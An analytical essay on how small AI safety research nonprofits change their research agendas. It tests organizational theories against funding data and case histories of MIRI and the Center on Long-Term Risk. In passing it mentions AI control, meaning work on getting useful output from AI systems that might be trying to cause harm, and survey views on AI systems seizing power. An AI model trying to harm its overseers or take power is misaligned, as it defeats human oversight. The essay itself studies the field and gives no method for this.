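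A small organization may not get the full benefit, though, because it has few chances to practise. At the 13 percent annual turnover of the young Stanford firms, 57 percent of the staff who went through a core change would still be there four years later. In an organization of ten, those who left could easily include the person who had led the change. Practising on small changes helps only if they resemble the large one. Frequent change may also make an organization less reliable, as Hannan and Freeman warned.

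A small organization is therefore usually better off without a standing capability for change if it rarely needs to change its core, if a single leader can redirect it without much planning, or if its funding will run out before the next change is likely. It is more likely to need one if its field changes every year or two and a botched change would force it to close.

A small organization can't afford a separate research unit, but it can adopt a simple rule, as Yahoo did. For example, on a fixed date each year, it could decide whether it would still choose to start its main project today. Such a rule could help it notice sooner that it needs to change, though it would still have to improvise the change.

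## What the theories predict for small AI safety research organizations

Most studies of core change cover organizations with many customers, such as newspapers and carmakers. Small AI safety research groups depend on grants from a few funders and produce findings that are hard to judge. Founders still run many of them, and people often join to help prevent a disaster. These differences affect how well the theories' predictions apply to these groups.

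A hypothetical ten-person nonprofit has the stated goal of helping humans oversee AI systems. Its agenda is to test whether the reasoning that AI models write out before answering matches how they reached the answer. If developers switch to models that write out no reasoning, this agenda will be obsolete, though the goal will still be relevant.

### Whether the theories' conditions hold

A research nonprofit that changes its work may need to persuade only one funder, rather than the thousands of buyers a carmaker has to win over when it changes its product. On Manifund's list of AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of donations in 2025 and 54 percent of those expected in 2026, although the list counts some money twice. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone in its donor list, *Funders*.

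Depending on one funder makes a core change quicker to arrange but riskier. Suppose each funder has a 70 percent chance of supporting the nonprofit's new agenda. The nonprofit has a 30 percent chance of losing all its money if it has one funder, but only about a 0.2 percent chance if it has five who give equal amounts and decide independently. The expected loss of income is 30 percent in both cases.

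AI safety has fewer independent sources of money than it has funders. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Manifund reports that Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

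Structural inertia theory also assumes that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations, which is only partly true for small AI safety groups. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking describes encouraging grantees to propose bigger plans. If funders reward ambition, a group that reliably produces the same kind of work has less of an advantage, which weakens the case for inertia. Funding is also growing quickly, so few groups may close for lack of money, and selection of any kind may be weak.

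The difficulty of judging alignment research can make an organization either more or less resistant to change. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results mean. In many fields, later work exposes mistakes in these judgments, but in alignment research a mistake may surface only after someone has deployed a dangerous AI. Bowkis and colleagues warn that most of the field's findings could be wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell.

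Hannan and Freeman would expect funders in this position to check a group's procedures and record, which rewards continuity. A group may also keep an outdated agenda for years because nothing clearly shows that it has stopped being useful. But Duckles and colleagues argue that nonprofits without clear measures of success tend to experiment in a crisis, and can overreact and change radically. Of the 31 closed nonprofits they studied, 18 had expanded or contracted on the way to closing. Both arguments could be right if groups change little while money is plentiful and change abruptly when it runs short.

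This condition applies more strongly to some agendas than to others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest, especially where experiments give feedback or formal methods apply. A group that tests released models should therefore notice a failing agenda sooner than a group that theorizes about much more capable systems.

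When a founder is in charge, resistance to change comes more from the founder personally. A founder with only a few staff can drop an agenda in a week, which is why Hannan and Freeman treated such organizations as an exception. But the founders in the Stanford study mostly kept their own approach. A founder-run group should therefore hardly change unless its founder changes their mind, in which case it should change very quickly.

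The effect of moral motives depends on what members believe in. In *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders, Coefficient Giving seeks people who "care more about solving big problems than making big profits". The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was answered by 59 people before a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent. The organizers invited people who already worked on such risks, so the figure doesn't represent the views of experts in general, but it suggests how serious the stakes seem to people who lead these groups.

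Members who mainly want to prevent a disaster may welcome a better agenda, but those who think their current agenda is the only serious one will probably fight to keep it. The survey contains some evidence of flexibility. In it, 73 percent of respondents wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average respondents leaned slightly toward putting less into preventing AI systems from seizing power themselves. But these answers are about the whole field, and people can recommend a new direction for a field more easily than they can accept one for their own team.

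### A fast group in a faster field

Because inertia is relative to the environment, a small research group can change faster than a manufacturer and still be more inert. Suppose an AI safety nonprofit needs 18 months to change its agenda and its field shifts every 12 months, while a manufacturer needs five years to change its core but its market shifts only every 20 years. The ratio of the time needed to the time between shifts is 1.5 for the nonprofit and 0.25 for the manufacturer, so the nonprofit is six times as inert even though it changes more than three times as fast.

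The manufacturer is out of step with its market for five years out of every 20, while the nonprofit is always out of step with its field. If the nonprofit starts changing when the field shifts in month 0, it finishes in month 18, six months after the next shift. If it immediately starts again, it finishes in month 36, when the field shifts again. Hannan and Freeman considered this cycle the worst outcome.

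The nonprofit could avoid this by changing faster. If it needed only nine months, its agenda would fit the field for three months out of every 12. It could also try to predict further ahead. If in month 0 it correctly guessed what the shift in month 12 would bring, and prepared for that instead, it would finish in month 18 and its agenda would fit for six months.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety agendas become obsolete, so the 12 months are an assumption. The best-documented change is in funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Its reasons included rapid progress in AI capabilities and the rise of AI agents that write software, both of which also change what safety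 researchers can study and how they work.

Funds have also changed quickly. A new fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which ran from 2017 until August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will do a lot to determine whether the field grows large enough in time. The imaginary nonprofit would take that whole period to change its agenda once.

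But a larger budget or a new model doesn't necessarily make a research question obsolete. If the nonprofit's questions stay useful for three years on average, its ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and it can keep up about half the time.

### What should change first and what should last

The theories predict that a group will change its methods sooner than its stated goal, because staff and funders signed up for the goal. The nonprofit could probably replace a test in weeks, but it would find it difficult to replace its agenda and would almost never consider giving up its goal of human oversight of AI. If this is right, groups will typically keep their founding purpose through several changes of project. Groups that rewrote their purpose to qualify for a grant but kept running the same experiments would be evidence against this prediction.

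Many stated goals are too broad for a fair test. A group that exists "to reduce risks from AI" could do almost any safety research without changing its stated goal. Researchers would have to look at groups whose goals rule out some kinds of safety research.

An organization's specialist skills and values should persist after it changes its research question, because they are the slowest parts of a capability to change. If the nonprofit switches from studying written reasoning to studying how AI agents trade with one another, it will probably keep collecting transcripts and checking them for false statements, even if the actual problem is the prices the agents charge. The prediction would be wrong if groups that took up new questions usually hired people with different training and adopted different methods.

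Old skills can still be useful, as Fujifilm found with its film base, so their survival alone doesn't show that they have become a core rigidity.

The March of Dimes, an American charity, only partly fits the expected order. It raised money to fight polio, and when the Salk vaccine made that goal nearly obsolete, it took up birth defects. (Duckles and colleagues, who use the example, mistakenly call the new cause infantile paralysis, which is another name for polio.) As expected, its skill at raising money outlasted its original question. But its organization also survived, while its goal changed. Goals may be less durable once an organization has achieved them.

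### Where new agendas should come from

The theories predict that new research agendas will come more from new organizations than from old ones that change direction. A new group can hire for the agenda from the start, while an old one has to retrain or replace people and renegotiate with funders. If this is right, most of the people working on an agenda a few years after it appears will belong to groups that began with it, rather than to older groups that switched to it.

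The result could depend on whether researchers count organizations or people. Suppose ten new organizations of five people each work on the new agenda, along with one older organization of 80 people that switched to it. The new organizations make up 91 percent of the organizations but employ only 38 percent of the people.

Funders' preferences could also produce the expected pattern. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how a tiny number of advisers vet projects and recruit founders for philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars. If these advisers prefer new groups, new agendas will arrive through new groups even if existing groups could have adopted them just as well.

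However, Coefficient also funds old groups generously. Alongside its $160 million for the new organization Resolution, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Better evidence would come from finding old and new groups that were funded for the same agenda at about the same time, and comparing how long each took to produce something that others used.

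A new organization can get funding quickly and still be slow to start work. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute still has to find an office, staff and a way of working together. If setting up takes longer than the time between shifts in the field, a new organization can be out of date before it finishes its first project.

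### What a change of agenda should cost

The theories predict that small groups will try to change their agendas more often than large ones, and will more often close in the attempt because they have less money in reserve. Closures should therefore be especially common in the year or two after a small group starts to change its agenda. This prediction fails if small groups that try to change close no more often than small groups that don't.

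A fair count would include changes that groups attempted but never completed. AI safety offers an unusual opportunity to count these attempts, because applicants to Manifund post their proposals publicly whether or not anyone funds them. Failed applications are common; a 2026 round by grantmaking.ai, an initiative under Manifund, funded 33 projects out of 581 applications.

There may still be too few closures to settle the question. Suppose 20 of 60 groups change their agenda, and 5 of those 20 close within three years, compared with 6 of the other 40. The closure rates are 25 and 15 percent, but chance could easily produce a difference that large.

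A group that changes its agenda should also lose staff, funders' trust and working routines, leaving it in some ways like a new organization. Signs of this would include resignations, smaller or shorter grants from existing funders, and a gap before the next useful result. If groups usually kept the same people, funders and pace of work after changing agenda, that would count against the prediction.

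Turnover at the Stanford firms was about 7 percent a year without a change of employment model and 21 percent with a complete one. At those rates, a group of ten has a 15 percent chance of losing at least two people in a year if it keeps its model and a 65 percent chance if it changes it completely. Two resignations after a change in a single group are therefore weak evidence that the change raised turnover, but the difference should be visible across several dozen groups.

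Rapid growth can have similar effects. If a group triples in size, two-thirds of its members are new even if nobody leaves, and they have to learn to work together whether or not the agenda changes. Researchers would therefore need to compare groups that grew at similar rates.

The loss of trust should also depend on what the funder thought it was paying for. According to Manifund, the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, funds people rather than set projects. A group with such a funder should find it easier to change its agenda than one whose grant is for a particular line of research.

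### When change should come

The theories predict that small AI safety organizations will change their research agendas mostly around the time a founder leaves or a funding crisis hits. Founders tend to defend their own choices, and nobody has a reason to question those choices while a grant is secure. The prediction would be wrong if most groups changed direction while their founder was still in charge and their funding was secure.

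Some agenda changes will fall close to a founder's departure by chance. If groups lose a founder once every eight years on average, the year before and the year after each departure make up a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of agenda changes should fall in those two years even if the two events are unrelated. The order of events also matters, because a founder may leave after colleagues have already decided on a new agenda, and because of that decision.

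A founder's departure can also end a group. One nonprofit in Duckles and colleagues' study closed after an accident left its director unable to work, and another closed when it lost the couple who led its workshops.

The theories predict that a small AI safety nonprofit will change in short overhauls, because its parts depend on one another. It can't take up a new agenda without different skills, and its current grant may not pay for them. So after a long period of small adjustments, it would change its agenda, senior staff and main funder within months of one another. A group that replaced its projects one at a time until none of its original work remained would be a counterexample, and many such groups would refute the prediction.

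This is hard to test on young organizations because their histories are short. If a three-year-old group has made three major changes at random times, the chance that all three fell within one year is 26 percent. For six months, the chance is only 7 percent, so a shorter window gives a fairer test.

A threat to a group's funding should change its budget before its habits, as digital media did at the newspapers Gilbert studied. If the nonprofit heard that its funder was losing interest in written reasoning, it might quickly move half its staff to a new topic but have them study it with the old tests. It would count against this prediction if threatened groups tried new ways of working before they moved much money.

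A group that has already lost its funding may have little money left to redirect, so the prediction applies mainly to threats a group sees coming. Such threats may be rare while total funding grows as fast as it did in 2026.

### Where the theories disagree

Meyer and colleagues distinguish four types of change. If half of all AI safety research moved to a new agenda within five years, for example, each type would imply a different account of how the move happened.

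| Type of change | How the new agenda would spread |
|---|---|
| Evolution: gradual change in a whole field | Old groups keep their agendas and shrink or close, while new groups take up the new one |
| Metamorphosis: sudden change in single organizations | Old groups hold out for years, then convert within months, often under a new director |
| Adaptation: gradual change in single organizations | Old groups move over one project at a time |
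| Revolution: sudden change in a whole field | New money or a new kind of AI system leads to many conversions and foundings at once |

Structural inertia theory predicts evolution, and punctuated equilibrium predicts metamorphosis. Dynamic capabilities theory best fits adaptation, since groups practised at changing should not need a crisis to start. In a revolution, researchers would have trouble telling the theories apart because all three kinds of change would happen at once. The growth in funding since 2024 may be such a revolution.

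The theories also make different predictions about groups that have already changed their agenda twice. If changing is a skill, the third change should be easier than the first. Structural inertia theory predicts that it will bring the same risks again, and the research on momentum suggests that the group might change even when it has no need to. To test these predictions, researchers could follow groups from their founding and see whether they lose fewer staff and take less time with each change. Groups that survive two changes were probably stronger to begin with, so the researchers would have to allow for that.

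The theories also disagree about founders. Hannan and Freeman's exception implies that a small group will change most easily while its founder is in charge. Punctuated equilibrium implies that it usually won't change until a successor takes over. The study of American magazines suggests that a group built on strong beliefs may not survive long enough to have a successor who can change it.

Research on identity predicts that a group called the Written Reasoning Institute will have more trouble changing its agenda than one called the Oversight Institute. If the difference disappears as soon as the first group is renamed, identity was probably a small part of the problem.

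### Surviving and being useful

Organizational ecology predicts which organizations survive, but survival is a poor measure of a research group's value. Duckles and colleagues cite Meyer and Zucker's term "permanently failing" for organizations that persist despite performing poorly. Charities may be prone to this because nobody can make money by taking over a bad one or selling its assets. Only 39 of the 229 charities in the wider study closed over about 14 years, which could mean that the survivors were sturdy or that some had outlived their usefulness.

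An AI safety group could likewise last for decades on research that turns out to be wrong. If its funders have no better way to judge it, it might even last because it is reliable and accountable, publishing on schedule and keeping excellent records.

Other groups close because they have done their work, as was true of six of the 31 closures that Duckles and colleagues examined. One group had campaigned for a change in local government, won it and stopped meeting. If AI companies adopted the imaginary nonprofit's tests and ran them on every new model, its ten members might reasonably shut it down and find other jobs. To tell that closure from a failure, a researcher would have to check whether anyone was still using the tests.

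## How the record of AI safety organizations compares

No one has studied failure rates among AI safety organizations as researchers have for newspapers and carmakers, but several people have tried to list the organizations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the fullest published count, lists 70 technical groups and 45 that work on policy, advocacy and related subjects. One technical group appears twice and six groups are on both lists, so there are 108 distinct entries. Many of these are AI companies, university groups, government bodies or individual researchers rather than mission-built research organizations.

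Of the 69 technical groups, 53 were founded in 2021 or later, and more than half have five staff or fewer. The author used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Commenters thought the count missed dozens of organizations, including Chinese institutes, as well as people who work on safety elsewhere. The count can also be too high. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

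Another survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), sorts the field by research agenda. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, left out policy, and mostly captured published work. In spring 2026 a contractor mapped the whole field for MATS, a program that trains safety researchers. MATS planned to publish the results later that year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) report that the same people appeared at several organizations and that many websites had apparently been started in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned.

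### Closures

The technical list marks three groups as closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a research group at New York University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI gave up most of its technical research but did not close, and it appears on the second list as an advocacy group founded in 2024. Anyone who used these lists to study selection would count one organization's change of core as a closure and a founding.

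Without MIRI, the list has two closures in about 280 organization-years, an implausibly low failure rate of roughly 0.7% a year. Fifteen of the groups were founded in 2024. If they had failed as often as American businesses do, about three would have closed within a year, but the list shows no closures among them. Generous funding may explain some of the difference, but closed groups are also hard to find. If 30 out of 100 groups had closed, and someone working from websites found 67 of the 70 open ones but only 3 of the 30 closed ones, the resulting list would have 70 groups and three closures, the same as the real one.

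Neither list includes AI Safety Support or Arkose, both of which have closed. They helped people enter the field and did not do research, but they depended on the same funders as research groups.

AI Safety Support ran out of money while it waited for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. By then its founder was burnt out and did not want to raise money again. An individual donor who could have funded it for a year had hesitated, assuming that the fund's silence meant it had concerns, when the fund was actually short of money. A group with several possible funders is therefore less secure than it looks if those funders take cues from one another. The stated cause of a closure can also be uncertain. One commenter blamed this one entirely on funding, but the founder said funding was only part of the reason.

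Arkose held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 to interest them in safety research. It applied to all the major funders of such work and got little or no feedback. With little money left, it chose to close rather than try to "massively change" its work to appeal to them. Structural inertia theory predicts closures like this, where an organization ends without changing its core. But Arkose did not know what funders wanted, so even a very flexible organization might have closed in its position.

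### Whether new agendas came through new organizations

The technical list gives each group one main research area. Of the 69 groups, 30 (43 percent) were founded in 2023 or later. The table shows this share for each area and includes groups marked as closed.

| Main research area | Groups | Founded in 2023 or later | Staff at those newer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (testing what AI models can and will do) | 3 | 3 | 100 of 100 |
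| AI security | 5 | 4 | 18 of 21 |
| Interpretability (explaining what happens inside models) | 10 | 7 | 65 of 122 |
| Safety of language models | 15 | 6 | 20 of 87 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of reasoning agents) | 4 | 1 | 1 of 18 |

Evaluations fit the prediction that new agendas arrive through new organizations, and agent foundations, an older agenda, is pursued mostly by older ones. But giving each group a single label hides much of what large organizations do. AI control means getting useful work from AI systems that might be trying to cause harm. Arb Research names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on it, alongside the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no AI developer had such defenses in place when the institute began studying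 them. Irving joined in 2024, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were using control monitors. Existing organizations can evidently add an agenda quickly when they don't have to give up another one.

New organizations can also continue old research agendas. Irving left AISI for family reasons and started Resolution with researchers from AISI's alignment team and the nonprofit Timaeus. Much of Resolution's initial research continues its founders' earlier work. The founders argued that existing theory groups were too small for the engineering that automated research requires, and that ideas passed too slowly between separate groups. They considered joining an AI company but wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proved very hard. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, so it may not stay small.

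Some existing organizations have started new ones for new work. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced a separate institute to connect AI developers with national security agencies. Ought, a nonprofit that began with alignment research, changed direction several times and at one point ran a prediction market. In 2023 it moved most of its staff into a new company, Elicit, which makes a research tool. A count of foundings would treat both as examples of selection, although in each case an existing organization was adapting.

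### MIRI from 2000 to 2026

MIRI has changed its main work five times and published its reasons for most of the changes.

| Turn | Core features that changed | Core features that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2003 | Goal: from building smarter-than-human AI quickly to making it safe | The founder's involvement |
| About 2006 | Main work: building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning | Goal |
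| 2013 | Main work: mathematics. Audience: mathematicians more than the public | Goal |
| 2017 | Skills: software engineering as well as mathematics | Goal, technical audience |
| 2023–2024 | Main work and skills: communications and policy. Audience: governments and the public | Broad goal, nonprofit form |

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. MIRI (2024) recounts that Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and that the organization turned to alignment around 2003. It says its goal has always been to ensure that the long-term future goes well, which is broad enough to cover both hurrying toward smarter-than-human AI in 2000 and campaigning to halt its development in 2026.

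MIRI changed direction quickly in 2013. After about three months of planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders, it reduced its public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research. It had recently changed its name from the Singularity Institute, handed its annual conference to Singularity University and moved its rationality training to a separate organization. MIRI (2013) explained that centers at Oxford and Cambridge could do outreach with more prestige, and that mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they shared its worries about AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in *Greetings from The Executive Director* (2013) that the move to research had been a goal for roughly a decade. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014) reduced outreach further. Giving up the conference may have left MIRI at a lasting disadvantage, since a reader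 of its newsletter wondered in 2024 how useful the conference would have been for the new campaign.

In 2017 MIRI began a research program that relied more on engineering, and planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). A year later, MIRI defended its decision to share less of its research by default (*2018 Update*, 2018). Hannan and Freeman would expect funders to punish an organization that makes its work harder to check. Yet MIRI received major support in 2020 and 2021, perhaps partly because some of its donors had made money in the cryptocurrency boom.

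Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020) that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. Money was not the problem, since MIRI described its funding as good and did not run a fundraiser that winter. MIRI scaled back its research and spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

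In 2023, MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and the language model GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected. They were also surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took warnings about extinction. This was a large change for an organization whose newsletter, according to MIRI (2024), had been on hiatus since July 2022. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in October 2023, was an insider who had been MIRI's contact for interested mathematicians in 2013. The announcement included a dissenting view that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

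MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it independent under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Even before the team left, the change took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, first through the decision process and then through job and grant applications.

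That December, MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, but did not know how many funders of its alignment research would support the new work (MIRI, 2024). A year later, it had a communications team of about seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team, and it still supported a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, not far below its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, so its budget had changed much less than its work.

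MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, including a matching grant, which was its largest ever but well short of the $6 million target (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. By mid-2026, MIRI was publishing news and commentary daily, and its governance researchers had written six papers for a conference workshop (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

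### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity with roots going back to 2013, is much smaller. It works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, mainly by reducing conflict between powerful AI systems. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025. One of his two successors, the research director Mia Taylor, left in August.

During this transition the charity narrowed its research to two agendas, a change that Center on Long-Term Risk staff describe as clarifying their focus. One agenda continues their older interest in conflict by developing "safe Pareto improvements", ways of bargaining that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. The other studies how AI models acquire undesirable personas in training. The organization was more than ten years old when it helped to develop this new agenda, which took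 it further into experiments on language models. There its staff led work on a training technique that Anthropic also found useful.

Departures in 2024 and 2025 hurt the Center on Long-Term Risk's community building most, and it had to cut that work back. It then sought $400,000 to expand in 2026. Both agendas were still running in mid-2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

### The predictions one by one

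| Prediction | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Methods change before the stated goal | The Center on Long-Term Risk kept its goal. MIRI has kept a broad one since 2003 | Weakly supported |
| Old skills and values outlast a change of research question | MIRI hired engineers, then communicators and policy researchers | Contradicted for skills, untested for values |
| New agendas come mostly through new organizations | Evaluations did, but older organizations also took up AI control and personas | Partly supported |
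| Small groups often close after trying to change their core | No list records attempted changes | Untested |
| Changing the agenda costs a group staff | MIRI's research team left, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lost staff | Supported |
| Changing the agenda costs a group funders' trust | MIRI raised more than ever | Contradicted |
| Change comes when a founder leaves or money runs short | MIRI's founder stayed, and its funding was good in 2020 | Contradicted |
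| Change comes in short overhauls | MIRI's 2013 turn was short, but its latest was not | Mixed |
| Threatened funding changes budgets before habits | No documented case | Untested |
| Practice makes later changes easier | MIRI's latest change took longest | Contradicted |
| A specific name makes change harder | No comparison of similar groups with different names | Untested |

The label "contradicted" here usually means that one organization did not behave as predicted, which shows that the prediction has exceptions but not that it is wrong for most groups. The Center on Long-Term Risk fits the prediction about timing better than MIRI does, since it refocused while its leadership was changing. The match is only partial, because Clifton was an executive director and may not have been a founder.

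The result for staff is also weaker than it looks. MIRI's leaders decided to part with the team, whereas the theories mainly predict resignations. At the Center on Long-Term Risk, some departures may have caused the new focus rather than resulted from it.

MIRI's donors seem to have accepted the change unusually well. Of the roughly 350 people who gave to the fundraiser, 155 had given before, and they provided 62 percent of the direct donations. But these figures leave out earlier donors who gave nothing this time, some of whom may have lost trust. Including the later gifts, MIRI raised about $16.3 million, 61 percent of it from Moskovitz, and one wealthy supporter can make up for many who leave. An employee commenting on the fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) said that MIRI mainly seeks donors who will let it try unusual things without justifying each one in detail. Such donors should be less troubled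 by a new strategy.

How long MIRI's latest change took depends on when it began. The new strategy, the new chief executive and the departure of the research team all came within about 18 months, which is under the two-year limit that Romanelli and Tushman used. If the change began in late 2020, when MIRI started to scale back the old program, it took about three and a half years. For much of that time, MIRI no longer believed in its old plan but had not found a new one. The case is therefore a poor test of whether practice at reorganizing helps, because even an organization that is good at it can't reorganize until it knows what to do next.

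MIRI had enough in reserve to spend two years looking for a plan, while Arkose ran out of money before it could do the same. MIRI's leaders wrote most of the record of its decisions, and they had reason to present each change as a sensible response to new evidence. We know about its failed research program in some detail because MIRI survived to describe it. If a five-person group had attempted a similar change in 2021 and closed a year later, it might have left only an abandoned website.
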